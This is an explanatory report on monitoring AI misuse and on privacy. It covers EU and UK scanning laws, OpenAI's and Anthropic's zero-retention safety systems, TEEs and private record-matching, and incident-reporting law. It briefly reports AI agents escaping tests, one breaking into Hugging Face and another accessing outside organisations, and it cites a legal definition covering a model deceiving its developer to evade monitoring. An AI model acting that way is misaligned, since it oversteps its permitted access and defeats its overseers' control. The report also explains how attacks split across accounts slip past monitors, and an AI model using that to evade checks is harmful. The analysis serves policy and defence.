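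*歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the negotiations, cites a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that says at least nine countries wanted providers to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Child-protection groups also support scanning. The digest reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, calls the matching of known images effective and protective of privacy, and that Eurochild, a network of children's organisations, has backed a coalition that wants a permanent legal basis covering grooming as well. The foundation's argument is well supported for known images, but it doesn't extend to grooming, because software has to interpret a conversation to detect it.

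The protection for encryption may not last. In June negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. On 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the Council. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the proposal would drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association, which opposes mass scanning in general, warns that this could permit client-side scanning. The change would not order companies to scan, but it would give them less legal reason to refuse. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning before national ambassadors met on 2 December. Negotiators hope to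 finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary exemption continues.

### Britain's unused power

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Ofcom must first decide that the technology is technically feasible. The Act does not allow Ofcom to require scans of private messages for terrorist content, so Parliament did limit the scope where critics expected it to grow.

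The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (July 2024) urged Ofcom not to approve any client-side scanning. The Internet Society campaigns for encryption, but it could cite a study prompted by the government's own programme. REPHRAIN, a national research centre, had evaluated government-funded prototypes against nine criteria, and in February 2023 none of them satisfied the criteria. Ofcom had not yet ruled on feasibility, and the Internet Society wants it to consider the whole system when it does. It argues that a scanner isn't feasible if it produces more alerts than the police can process, however well it performs in a laboratory.

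### Matching a picture and judging a conversation

A fingerprint match means that a photo is probably a copy of one that a person has already examined and found illegal. A detector for AI misuse has no list of examined material to match against, so it has to classify new text, and whether that text is harmful often depends on who is asking and why.

Anthropic's weapons detector flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, which is more than 16,000 times NeuralHash's measured rate of false matches. The comparison is rough, because some of the flags were correct and the detector checks exchanges while NeuralHash checks photos, but no plausible correction would make the two error rates equal.

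Apple's threshold of 30 matches wouldn't help much either, because it relies on false matches being independent of each other. A nurse who asks an AI system about overdoses every working day could get 30 false flags in six weeks.

### Who receives the result

Levy and Robinson also propose a scanner quite different from Apple's, in which a language model on a child's phone would look for signs of grooming, warn the child and suggest reporting the conversation to a moderator. Nothing would leave the phone unless the child agreed. A false alarm could still damage an innocent friendship, as they acknowledge, but it would not put anyone under investigation.

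Abelson and colleagues maintain that their analysis holds regardless of whom the scanner notifies, which seems too broad. If only the user sees the warning, a government learns nothing from it, and nobody can use a false match to frame someone. But they are right that a later update could add reporting to a scanner that only warns the user, and that notifying family members can be dangerous. A scanner that tells parents about nude pictures could reveal that a child is gay, and an abusive partner who controls a scanner could learn much more.

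Local processing alone does not make surveillance acceptable. Abelson and colleagues call client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed", because the software searches everyone without requiring a warrant or suspicion. They add that expense has always limited surveillance. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, so the police had to choose their targets. Once every phone has a scanner, another search costs almost nothing. Users therefore need to know who chose what a detector looks for and who learns the result, as well as where the detector runs.

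The objections apply to a local detector of AI misuse as follows.

| Objection | If it only warns the user | If it reports to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can widen its targets | Does little harm until an update adds blocking or reports | Applies more strongly than to image matching, since a language model can look for any topic |
| Users can't inspect it | Largely fails, because users can try it on their own text | Applies in part, because users may not know what it reported |
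| Errors add up | Causes annoyance | Applies much more strongly than to image matching |
| It is a new weakness | Applies if it can read other apps | Applies, and attackers may also provoke or forge reports |
| It searches people without suspicion | Fails if the user chose it | Applies |

Detectors for AI misuse are easier to inspect because most of the material they look for is legal to possess. A company can publish examples of the fraudulent messages its detector should catch, though publishing similar examples about weapons would be unwise.

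The table matters most when the AI model runs on the device. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider receives the prompt anyway, so checking it locally exposes little new information. A detector that also reads the user's notes and messages would expose much more. A local detector for prompt injection raises the fewest objections. Abelson and colleagues contrast scanning with antivirus software, which protects the device's owner. An injection detector also protects the owner, as long as it doesn't send reports without asking.

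### An assistant in an encrypted chat

Companies are adding AI assistants to encrypted messaging apps, where they can summarise conversations and suggest replies. To do this, the assistant has to read the decrypted messages. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) centres on the question "Whose bot is it?" Users tend to treat the assistant as a personal tool, but it belongs to a company that decides what happens to the data.

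Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to summarise a long encrypted chat in which a friend describes his drug use. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the friend's messages leave the encrypted chat, and the provider's misuse detector may examine them along with her request. This can happen without the friend's knowledge, even though no law ordered a scan and nobody set out to search private messages.

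Knodel and Fábrega recommend processing messages on the device whenever possible. They would allow a task that needs a larger model to run elsewhere only if no third party can see the content and the provider uses it solely to answer that user's request. They consider sealed hardware better than ordinary servers but weaker than end-to-end encryption. Computing on encrypted data would be strong enough, but it is still too slow for large models. They also reject using encrypted messages to train shared models, because a model may later reproduce messages it has memorised.

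Even a local assistant needs limits, because if it has a misuse detector that sends reports, asking it to summarize a chat would make the detector scan the whole chat. A detector that checks only the user's own instructions would avoid most of this scanning, but it would miss instructions planted in the messages. A separate check could look for planted instructions and warn only the user.

Knodel and Fábrega want assistants in encrypted apps to be off by default, with separate consent for each feature. EFF, an American digital-rights group, likewise says that AI built into a device should never read encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in. But one person in a conversation can't consent for the other. If the woman lets the assistant read her messages, it also reads the ones about drugs, which her friend wrote. An app could at least show everyone in a chat when somebody has switched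 an assistant on, so that the friend could decide what to write next.

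## Can a provider find patterns without reading the content?

Software can't compare requests it never reads, so any system that finds patterns has to process the content somewhere. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system for business customers in which software reads the content and the customer keeps the records. Both systems came out of a dispute that began in June over logs.

### Thirty days of logs

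On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days when they used its most capable models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode organisations' existing zero data retention agreements. Organisations could keep those terms only for other models, so any that wanted both zero retention and the new models had to separate them, for example by allowing retention in one workspace and using the new models only there.

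Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests, and it restricted who could view the requests it stored. By default, no employee could open a conversation. A small group of approved reviewers could do so in certain cases, such as after a detector had flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded every access. The system deleted the data after 30 days, except for flagged conversations and anything the law required Anthropic to keep.

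These controls didn't solve the customers' problem. A company that lets a new vendor hold its clients' data has to notify those clients and revise its contracts. Some rules also limit who may read a privileged legal file or a drug-safety report, and under those rules a reviewer at Anthropic is an outsider, however careful.

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that a monitor needs some context over time, although Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presents their policies as rivals. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks the companies differed over how much raw content the provider needs. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep only the alert and leave the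 case with the customer.

Anthropic then moved towards OpenAI's position. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest American banks. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) attributes the change to customer pressure.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications. For those customers, it suspended the storage it had called necessary in June. Its real-time detectors kept running, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. Anthropic presumably considers internal use by vetted companies a small risk, but thieves also steal keys from such companies.

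Both systems are now in use. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. Pogorelec (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, that Anthropic had opened a public beta. The beta covers Anthropic's own developer platform and the Claude services of Amazon and Google, and Microsoft's Foundry is due to follow. Neither system changes much for individuals. OpenAI's does not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, and the June rule still applies to Anthropic's non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

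### A stolen key under each system

Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and spends three weeks asking a model for the parts of an intrusion tool, one harmless-looking part at a time. Private Safety Processing would handle this in five steps.

1. Check. A detector examines each request as it arrives, as it would for any customer.
2. Store. If the detector refers a request for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank may not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index that shows where the record is, but no copy.
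3. Compare. OpenAI's software reads related records together and looks for a pattern. If the bank has added its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't open them.
4. Alert. The bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only a category, such as cyber misuse, and a severity.
5. Respond. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The bank's staff can check the requests against their own systems, find that none of their software made them, and cancel the key.

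The storage and indexing details come from Convective's account of OpenAI's implementation guide. The system can compare only what it has stored. If the detector finds nothing odd in any of the thief's 100 requests and the sampling rule selects 1 percent, the chance that at least two of them are stored is about one in four. OpenAI could raise the sampling rate, but the bank would then have to hold more of its clients' encrypted data for a month.

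Enterprise Frontier Safeguards appears to keep more. The bank stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, and automated systems check a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen keys. They can also flag an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. When they find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team can retrieve it from storage or feed it into the software that collects its other alerts, then open the logs itself to see what happened.

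| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Requests that a detector refers or a sampling rule selects | Prompts and answers, examined in a rolling window |
| Where | Customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft | Customer's storage at Amazon or Google |
| Who holds the keys | OpenAI and, if it chooses, the customer, with both keys then needed | The customer, if it chooses |
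| Whose software reads it | OpenAI's | Anthropic's system, run by the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google |
| Who gets the alert | Customer in full, OpenAI as category and severity | Customer |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer |
| Who can appeal | Customer, who may share evidence with OpenAI | Anthropic's announcement gives no procedure |

OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the records itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a bank that wants to exclude Anthropic's reviewers should check that it has selected fully automated review as well as customer-owned storage.

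Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what the company learns when a customer receives a flag. It probably learns something, since Anthropic keeps its detectors' results to enforce its policies, even under ordinary zero-retention agreements.

OpenAI can restrict an account based on a category and a severity, without anyone at the company reading the content. A bank appealing the decision can explain its work in general terms, but the most convincing evidence would be the prompts, which it adopted the system to avoid sharing. The right to appeal belongs to the business, and OpenAI's announcement makes no provision for the bank's customer, who may have typed the request into the bank's chatbot.

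Sending the alert to the customer works well against an outside thief or a dishonest employee, but if the customer itself is running a fraud, the alert warns the culprit. Providers mainly guard against this by offering these terms only to organisations they have vetted. That protection is weaker when the vetted organisation is a software company that passes the terms on to its own business customers, as Anthropic allows for certain products.

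### What "zero" leaves out

OpenAI lists several exceptions in its rules for developers.

- Suspected child abuse images. As described earlier, OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero retention.
- Private Retention. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers. It then keeps their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. For at least one service, it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests.
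- Safety Retention. This is the power, mentioned earlier, to withdraw zero retention in order to investigate or prevent severe harm. OpenAI's employees may then read what the detectors flag.
- Features that need storage. Saved conversations, uploaded files and hosted agents don't qualify for zero retention. For features that do, encrypted intermediate data may stay on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours.
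- Other companies' tools. When a model calls an outside service, that service's own retention rules apply.

OpenAI must give written notice of Private Retention too, but its rules don't require a severe risk to justify it. They refer readers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper for details. A hospital that depends on zero retention for a particular model would be wise to ask what could trigger the change and how much notice it would get.

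Zero retention also applies to only one company in the supply chain. If an insurer builds its app on another company's software, which in turn uses OpenAI's model, OpenAI may delete everything while the software company keeps it. Convective therefore advises buyers to get the terms for the whole chain in writing.

### Proof of what the server is running

When OpenAI stores the records itself, it promises that its personnel have no copy of the customer's keys. But software that OpenAI wrote still has to decrypt the records to compare them, and a customer can't easily tell whether that software does anything else with them. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) and attestation can make this easier to check.

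In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the memory of a protected program with a key that never leaves the chip. The program can work on readable text, but an administrator who inspects the machine's memory sees only encrypted data. Recent graphics chips have a similar mode, so large models can also run this way. When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. A remote user can check the signature and the fingerprint before sending anything.

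Meta built Private Processing, announced in 2025, so that WhatsApp users could have an AI model summarise encrypted messages without letting Meta read them. A request goes through these steps.

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running a genuine copy of WhatsApp but not whose it is.
2. It connects through a relay that another company operates, so Meta doesn't learn the phone's network address.
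3. The TEE sends its signed fingerprint. The phone compares it with a list of approved software that an outside company also holds, and disconnects if it doesn't match.
4. The phone and the TEE agree on a temporary key, and the phone sends the messages encrypted with it.
5. The model writes the summary inside the TEE and returns it. The system doesn't keep the messages afterwards.

Meta's Incognito Chat uses the same approach for private conversations with the company's AI assistant. Marlinspike's chatbot, Confer, also runs its models in TEEs. Unlike Private Processing, it saves past chats, but encrypts them with a key derived from a passkey on the user's device. Confer also publishes its server software in a form that other people can rebuild, so anyone can compile the code, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one the server presents.

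Few users will do any of this themselves. The app does the checking, and it comes from the company whose servers it checks, so users depend on outside researchers to inspect both the app and the servers. They also have to trust the chip manufacturer, which certifies the signing keys. Researchers with physical access to servers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware, and a cloud company has the same access to its own machines. Attestation also shows only which program is running, not whether it has mistakes.

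Some monitoring can continue in a sealed service. The model can refuse, and a detector inside the TEE can block an answer before it leaves. The operator can limit how many requests each credential or account makes. But Private Processing deliberately prevents Meta from linking requests to a person, and without stored messages there is nothing to search later. If someone spread a project over three weeks, their requests would seem to come from different people. Confer has accounts, so it could limit or close one with unusual activity, but it would have to judge from the amount and timing of use.

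### Could customers check the new systems in the same way?

OpenAI did not mention attestation in its August announcement, and neither did Anthropic in its September one. Customers can do some checking, because storage in their own cloud account comes with an access log. A bank, for example, can see that the monitoring software opened 4,000 records at 3 a.m. It can also withdraw its key to stop the software from opening more records, but it can't see what the software did with the records after decrypting them.

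Attestation could address that, and Tetali discusses it and its difficulties in the talk on private infrastructure mentioned at the beginning. One difficulty is software updates. Every change to a detector changes its fingerprint, and a provider may want to update detectors daily during an attack. Banks would be slow to approve each new version, and approving them automatically would give the banks very little protection.

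Secrecy causes a similar problem. Customers want to inspect the monitoring software, but the provider wants to hide the detector from attackers. A reasonable compromise would be to put the detector inside a small outer program and publish only that program. The outer program would release only a category and a severity. With 16 categories and 4 severity levels, there are 64 possible alerts, so each alert carries at most 6 bits. Even if someone secretly rewrote the detector to copy out a bank's files, it would leak less than one typed character per alert. The outer program would also need to limit the number of alerts, because the detector could leak more by sending many.

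### If each customer's logs stay apart

A project split among several customers' accounts is the hardest case for these systems. As the earlier odds example shows, evidence that is nearly conclusive when kept together becomes almost worthless when divided into ten parts.

Both companies promise to look beyond a single request. OpenAI lists attackers who "coordinate across accounts" among the risks that require a wider view, and says its system finds patterns across "related interactions". Anthropic says it needs to correlate data "across time and accounts". A single customer, such as a large bank, may have hundreds of accounts, so both descriptions would fit a system that never compares one customer with another. Neither company says in its announcement whether its software reads different customers' records together.

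Anthropic can't look for patterns in its traffic on Amazon Bedrock or in Google-managed deployments, because the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. If a thief uses one stolen key at Amazon and another on Anthropic's own platform, no single system has both sets of logs. The June rule had the same limitation.

Whether OpenAI can find patterns without reading the content may depend on what its index holds. An index of storage locations alone wouldn't help it compare content. If the index also held an embedding of each request, OpenAI could group similar requests from different customers, but the index would reveal far more, because software can often reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding. Convective's summary doesn't include enough detail to tell which kind of index OpenAI has.

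Providers also have information that zero retention doesn't remove. OpenAI's rules distinguish customer content from "system data", which includes account details and usage statistics. A provider that receives requests directly also knows the network address they come from. If requests from one address use ten companies' keys in a week, the provider can notice without reading a prompt. This method fails when the attacker uses different addresses or works through the companies' own chatbots, whose requests reach the provider from each company's server.

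Counting alerts is a weaker substitute. Suppose 1,000 customers each produce an average of two medium-severity cyber alerts a week. The weekly total would be about 2,000 and would typically vary by about 45 (the square root of 2,000) by chance. Ten more alerts from a divided attack would be too few to stand out. They would be obvious in a narrower category, such as attacks on water systems, if its usual total were three a week. Narrower categories let the provider detect more attacks, but they also reveal more about what each customer is working on.

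### Ways to join records privately

Several known techniques could let a provider or an independent body compare customers without collecting their logs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced using any of them for this purpose.

The method that takes the least computation is a private count. Each bank reports 1 if it has seen a certain pattern and 0 if not, and splits its report between two servers run by different organisations. To report 1, a bank picks a random number *r* and sends *r* to one server and 1 − *r* to the other. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the sum of the two totals is the number of banks that have seen the pattern. Each bank's answer stays private from both servers as long as they don't share the individual numbers they receive.

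The published count could still reveal a bank's answer to anyone who knew all the other banks' answers, so the servers can add noise. Differential privacy measures the protection with a number *ε*. Adding or removing one bank changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, or about 2.7 when *ε* = 1. At *ε* = 1, the servers' noise would typically shift the count by only 1 or 2, so a pattern seen at ten banks would still be detectable. If 1,000 banks each added their own noise because they didn't trust the servers, the total error would be about 45, which would hide that pattern. Publishing more counts also weakens the protection. A year of weekly counts at *ε* = 1 has a combined *ε* of up to 52, which guarantees almost no privacy.

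Somebody also has to decide in advance what to count. Private matching avoids this, because each bank can submit whatever looks suspicious, such as the email address of a chatbot user. The banks convert each item *x* into a number *H*(*x*) in a mathematical group where nobody knows a fast way to undo exponentiation. Bank A raises its numbers to a secret power *a*, and bank B raises its own to a secret power *b*. They exchange the results and each applies its own power to the other's list. Since

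(*H*(*x*)^*a*)^*b* = (*H*(*x*)^*b*)^*a*,

two items end up as the same number if they were the same to begin with, and otherwise the numbers look random. The banks learn which items they share and how long each other's lists are.

This is fast for two banks, but 1,000 customers form 499,500 pairs, so they would need a central service. A dishonest participant could also fill its list with guesses to find out whether a particular person uses another bank's chatbot, so the service would have to limit the length of the lists and track who submits what. A more basic weakness is that exact matching finds only repetition. It would catch a thief who reuses an email address or a piece of code, but not one who sends ten different parts of a tool through ten companies.

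Connecting different parts of one project requires interpreting the text. The most practical place to do this is probably a shared TEE. Each customer's key service would check the TEE's attestation and release a key only to the approved program. Inside the TEE, a stateful monitor could group requests by content across customers, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does across accounts, and a language model could assess the groups. The TEE would then send each affected customer the numbers identifying its own suspicious records, and send the provider only the category, the severity and the number of customers involved.

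Pooling requests in a shared TEE would restore most of what a provider can see when it holds all the logs, but a flaw in that TEE could expose every participant at once, rather than the single bank exposed by a flaw in its own storage. Even a correct alert can leak information, since a bank that learns of an attack on four companies in its industry may guess which ones. Processing only requests that a detector has flagged as suspicious would reduce the exposure and the cost. It would also miss any part of the tool that looked entirely innocent, so the participants would have to choose how suspicious a request must be before it enters the pool.

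### When no outsider can read the evidence

Anthropic concedes that human reviewers are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under the new systems, the reviewer works for the customer, which is an improvement for many flags. A bank's security team can find out in one phone call whether an employee was running an authorised test, while a reviewer at Anthropic could only guess from the text.

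The team may also have reasons to ignore an alert, since acting on it could mean closing a profitable product or admitting to a regulator that someone stole a key. A small company may have nobody to read the alerts. Gogia says zero retention moves forensic work to the customer rather than removing it, and that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record. Customers who need evidence for a court or an insurer will have to keep their own records, probably for longer than 30 days.

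Providers also lose a source of knowledge. Anthropic's investigators traced the French agency's news sites by following details that a category and severity level wouldn't convey. A new kind of attack may not fit any existing category. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also doesn't train its detectors on data in customers' storage, so the detectors can't learn directly from the attacks on these customers. The loss is limited for now because most users don't qualify for zero retention. The distillation networks, with their thousands of fraudulent accounts, would have had trouble getting approval for it.

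Without reading any content, a provider also can't tell how often its detectors are wrong. Customers could report how many alerts were real, without sending the prompts. That would give the share of correct alerts, though a customer with something to hide would report a real alert as a false alarm.

Missed attacks are harder to measure. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will usually contain none, so reading samples would achieve little even if customers allowed it. Staged attacks would work better. An outside tester could split a mock intrusion across the accounts of ten willing customers, without telling the provider when, and see whether anyone received an alert.

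## What do laws and regulators expect?

Neither EU law nor American federal law requires AI companies to read every conversation, and neither prescribes where a detector must run. Legislators have instead required companies to manage risks and report certain events, and have restricted what they may collect and whom they may tell. (Separate laws, covered earlier, govern the scanning of private messages for child abuse images.)

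| Law | Effect on monitoring | Effect on records |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Requires developers to track risks and serious incidents | Developers that follow the Code of Practice keep incident files for five years |
| EU data-protection law | Limits it | Companies must delete personal data they no longer need |
| US communications privacy law | Permits it under several exceptions | Restricts disclosure to outsiders |
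| US law on child abuse material | Requires reports but not searches | Companies preserve what they report for a year |
| California's and New York's frontier AI laws | Require reports of the gravest incidents | No general duty to store conversations |

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, contains the EU's main duties for frontier developers. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The EU presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, and track and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 55 doesn't mention users' prompts or logs.

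The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Following the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

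The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires developers to keep gathering information about their models' abilities and effects after release. It gives eleven examples of how to do this that developers must take into account, including collecting users' feedback, paying people to find flaws, looking for signs of the model's use in known malware and on public forums, and "privacy-preserving logging" of inputs and outputs. A company could therefore leave the logs with its customers, or run its detector in sealed hardware, and still comply, as long as it learns enough to judge whether the model's risks remain acceptable.

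A separate provision on safety measures covers detectors, listing monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs as one of eight examples. The measures a developer chooses must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". A detector that a laptop's owner can switch off would hardly meet that standard as the only safeguard against misuse.

The Code sets these deadlines for a first report to the Commission's AI Office.

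| What the model contributed to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report covers the harm, the victims and the chain of events. Later reports must add the inputs that led to the harm and any related patterns the developer has detected, such as near misses.

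The deadlines start on the day the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that sees less of its users' activity may report later, or never. The drafters anticipated part of this problem, noting that evidence may be lost or overwritten before a developer hears of an incident and concluding that the developer has to keep track of relevant information beforehand. Developers must also look through police and media reports and tell customers how to report incidents. For a provider whose customers hold the logs, those customers' reports may be the main source of evidence.

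### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

Its first inquiry concerns AI agents that escaped from tests. Over the summer an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office considered the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and had sent them requests for information by mid-October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests also covered "monitoring how models are used", according to a Euronews report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

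On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

The Commission would first have to show that the EU AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The Act's preamble supports that view, since it calls for reports when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, but a preamble only helps courts interpret the binding articles. Developers have a list of examples, but the Commission has not yet decided a case that would establish how much monitoring is enough.

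### Data protection and shorter records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) encourages companies to keep less personal data. A company needs a legal ground to process such data, and for security monitoring it often argues that its legitimate interest outweighs the intrusion. It may collect only the data it needs for that purpose and must delete the data when it no longer needs it. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so a provider that keeps conversations for 30 days has to justify that period. Anthropic's ten-day investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign would help justify keeping conversations for a few weeks, but not for years.

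The Code's five-year rule conflicts with this less than it seems to, because it covers documentation of incidents, not all conversations, and leaves other EU law in force. A developer can delete ordinary conversations on schedule, preserve flagged ones while it investigates, and keep for five years only what explains the incident.

Attacks spread over many requests are difficult to handle because the evidence consists of requests that looked harmless when they arrived. Replacing old conversations with short summaries or embeddings would intrude less on users' privacy, but these are still personal data if the company can link them to someone.

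The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows them, it usually gives the person a right to human review. Losing a job would count as a significant effect, but losing a chatbot account may not. So even if an employer uses an automated monitor to avoid having people read conversations, someone may need to read a few of them before the employer acts on the monitor's alerts.

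Britain has kept similar data-protection rules, but its Online Safety Act was not written with chatbots in mind. Ofcom, the regulator, says the Act covers chatbots that let users share content with each other, that search several websites, or that can generate pornography. A private chat with any other bot fell outside it. In February 2026 the government announced it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties require companies to assess and reduce the risk of such content, which usually calls for some form of detection.

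### What American federal law permits

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts companies' access to their users' communications. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that AI companies can still monitor under exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business, and protecting the company's rights and property. They usually claim consent through their privacy policies, though critics often question whether that is legally enough. The law doesn't require them to monitor or to keep logs of ordinary conversations.

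A company that finds apparent child abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the contents of the report for a year. It has no duty to search for such material, partly because of the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government but not by private companies. A company that searched on the government's orders might count as the government's agent. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court accepted the reporting duty because companies remain "free to choose not to search their users' data".

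De Mello Barreto warns that requiring companies to report only what they find may discourage them from looking. They could even move their models onto users' devices, where they would find nothing.

Congress could instead require AI companies to keep records, as it does with banks. The Supreme Court upheld the bank rules in 1974, partly because the government needed legal process to see the records and because the rules covered specific kinds of transaction. But a chatbot conversation can reveal far more than a bank transfer, and in a 2018 case about phone location records, the court gave stronger protection to revealing digital data. A law that made AI companies store every conversation could therefore be challenged. De Mello Barreto suggests limiting any such law to signs of catastrophic misuse, with fixed deletion dates and a ban on using the data for other investigations.

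### State laws and the bills before Congress

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The definition is too narrow to cover an ordinary scam or a threat against one person.

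New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. Neither state has a general requirement that developers store users' conversations, but a developer with no records would struggle to explain an incident within 72 hours.

Congress has passed no equivalent. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals would affect monitoring mostly indirectly.

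| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Likely effect on logs and incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No binding federal safety standards | The July version required incident reports and independent audits, and auditors would want evidence that monitoring works |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator could make monitoring a condition of approval |
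| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability when models take unintended actions that harm third parties | Developers would have a reason to keep records of what their agents did, since they might need them in court |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but the revised bill would allow one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if that act passed quickly, the state laws would remain the main American rules until at least mid-2028.

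The White House is acting sooner through its SI Force, which has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases.

### When must a provider warn the police?

American communications law allows but doesn't require a provider to contact the police when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's referrals therefore mostly follow the company's own rules. A California law on companion chatbots requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The software therefore has to detect such thoughts, but the operator doesn't have to tell anyone else.

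EU law goes further for some companies. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service.

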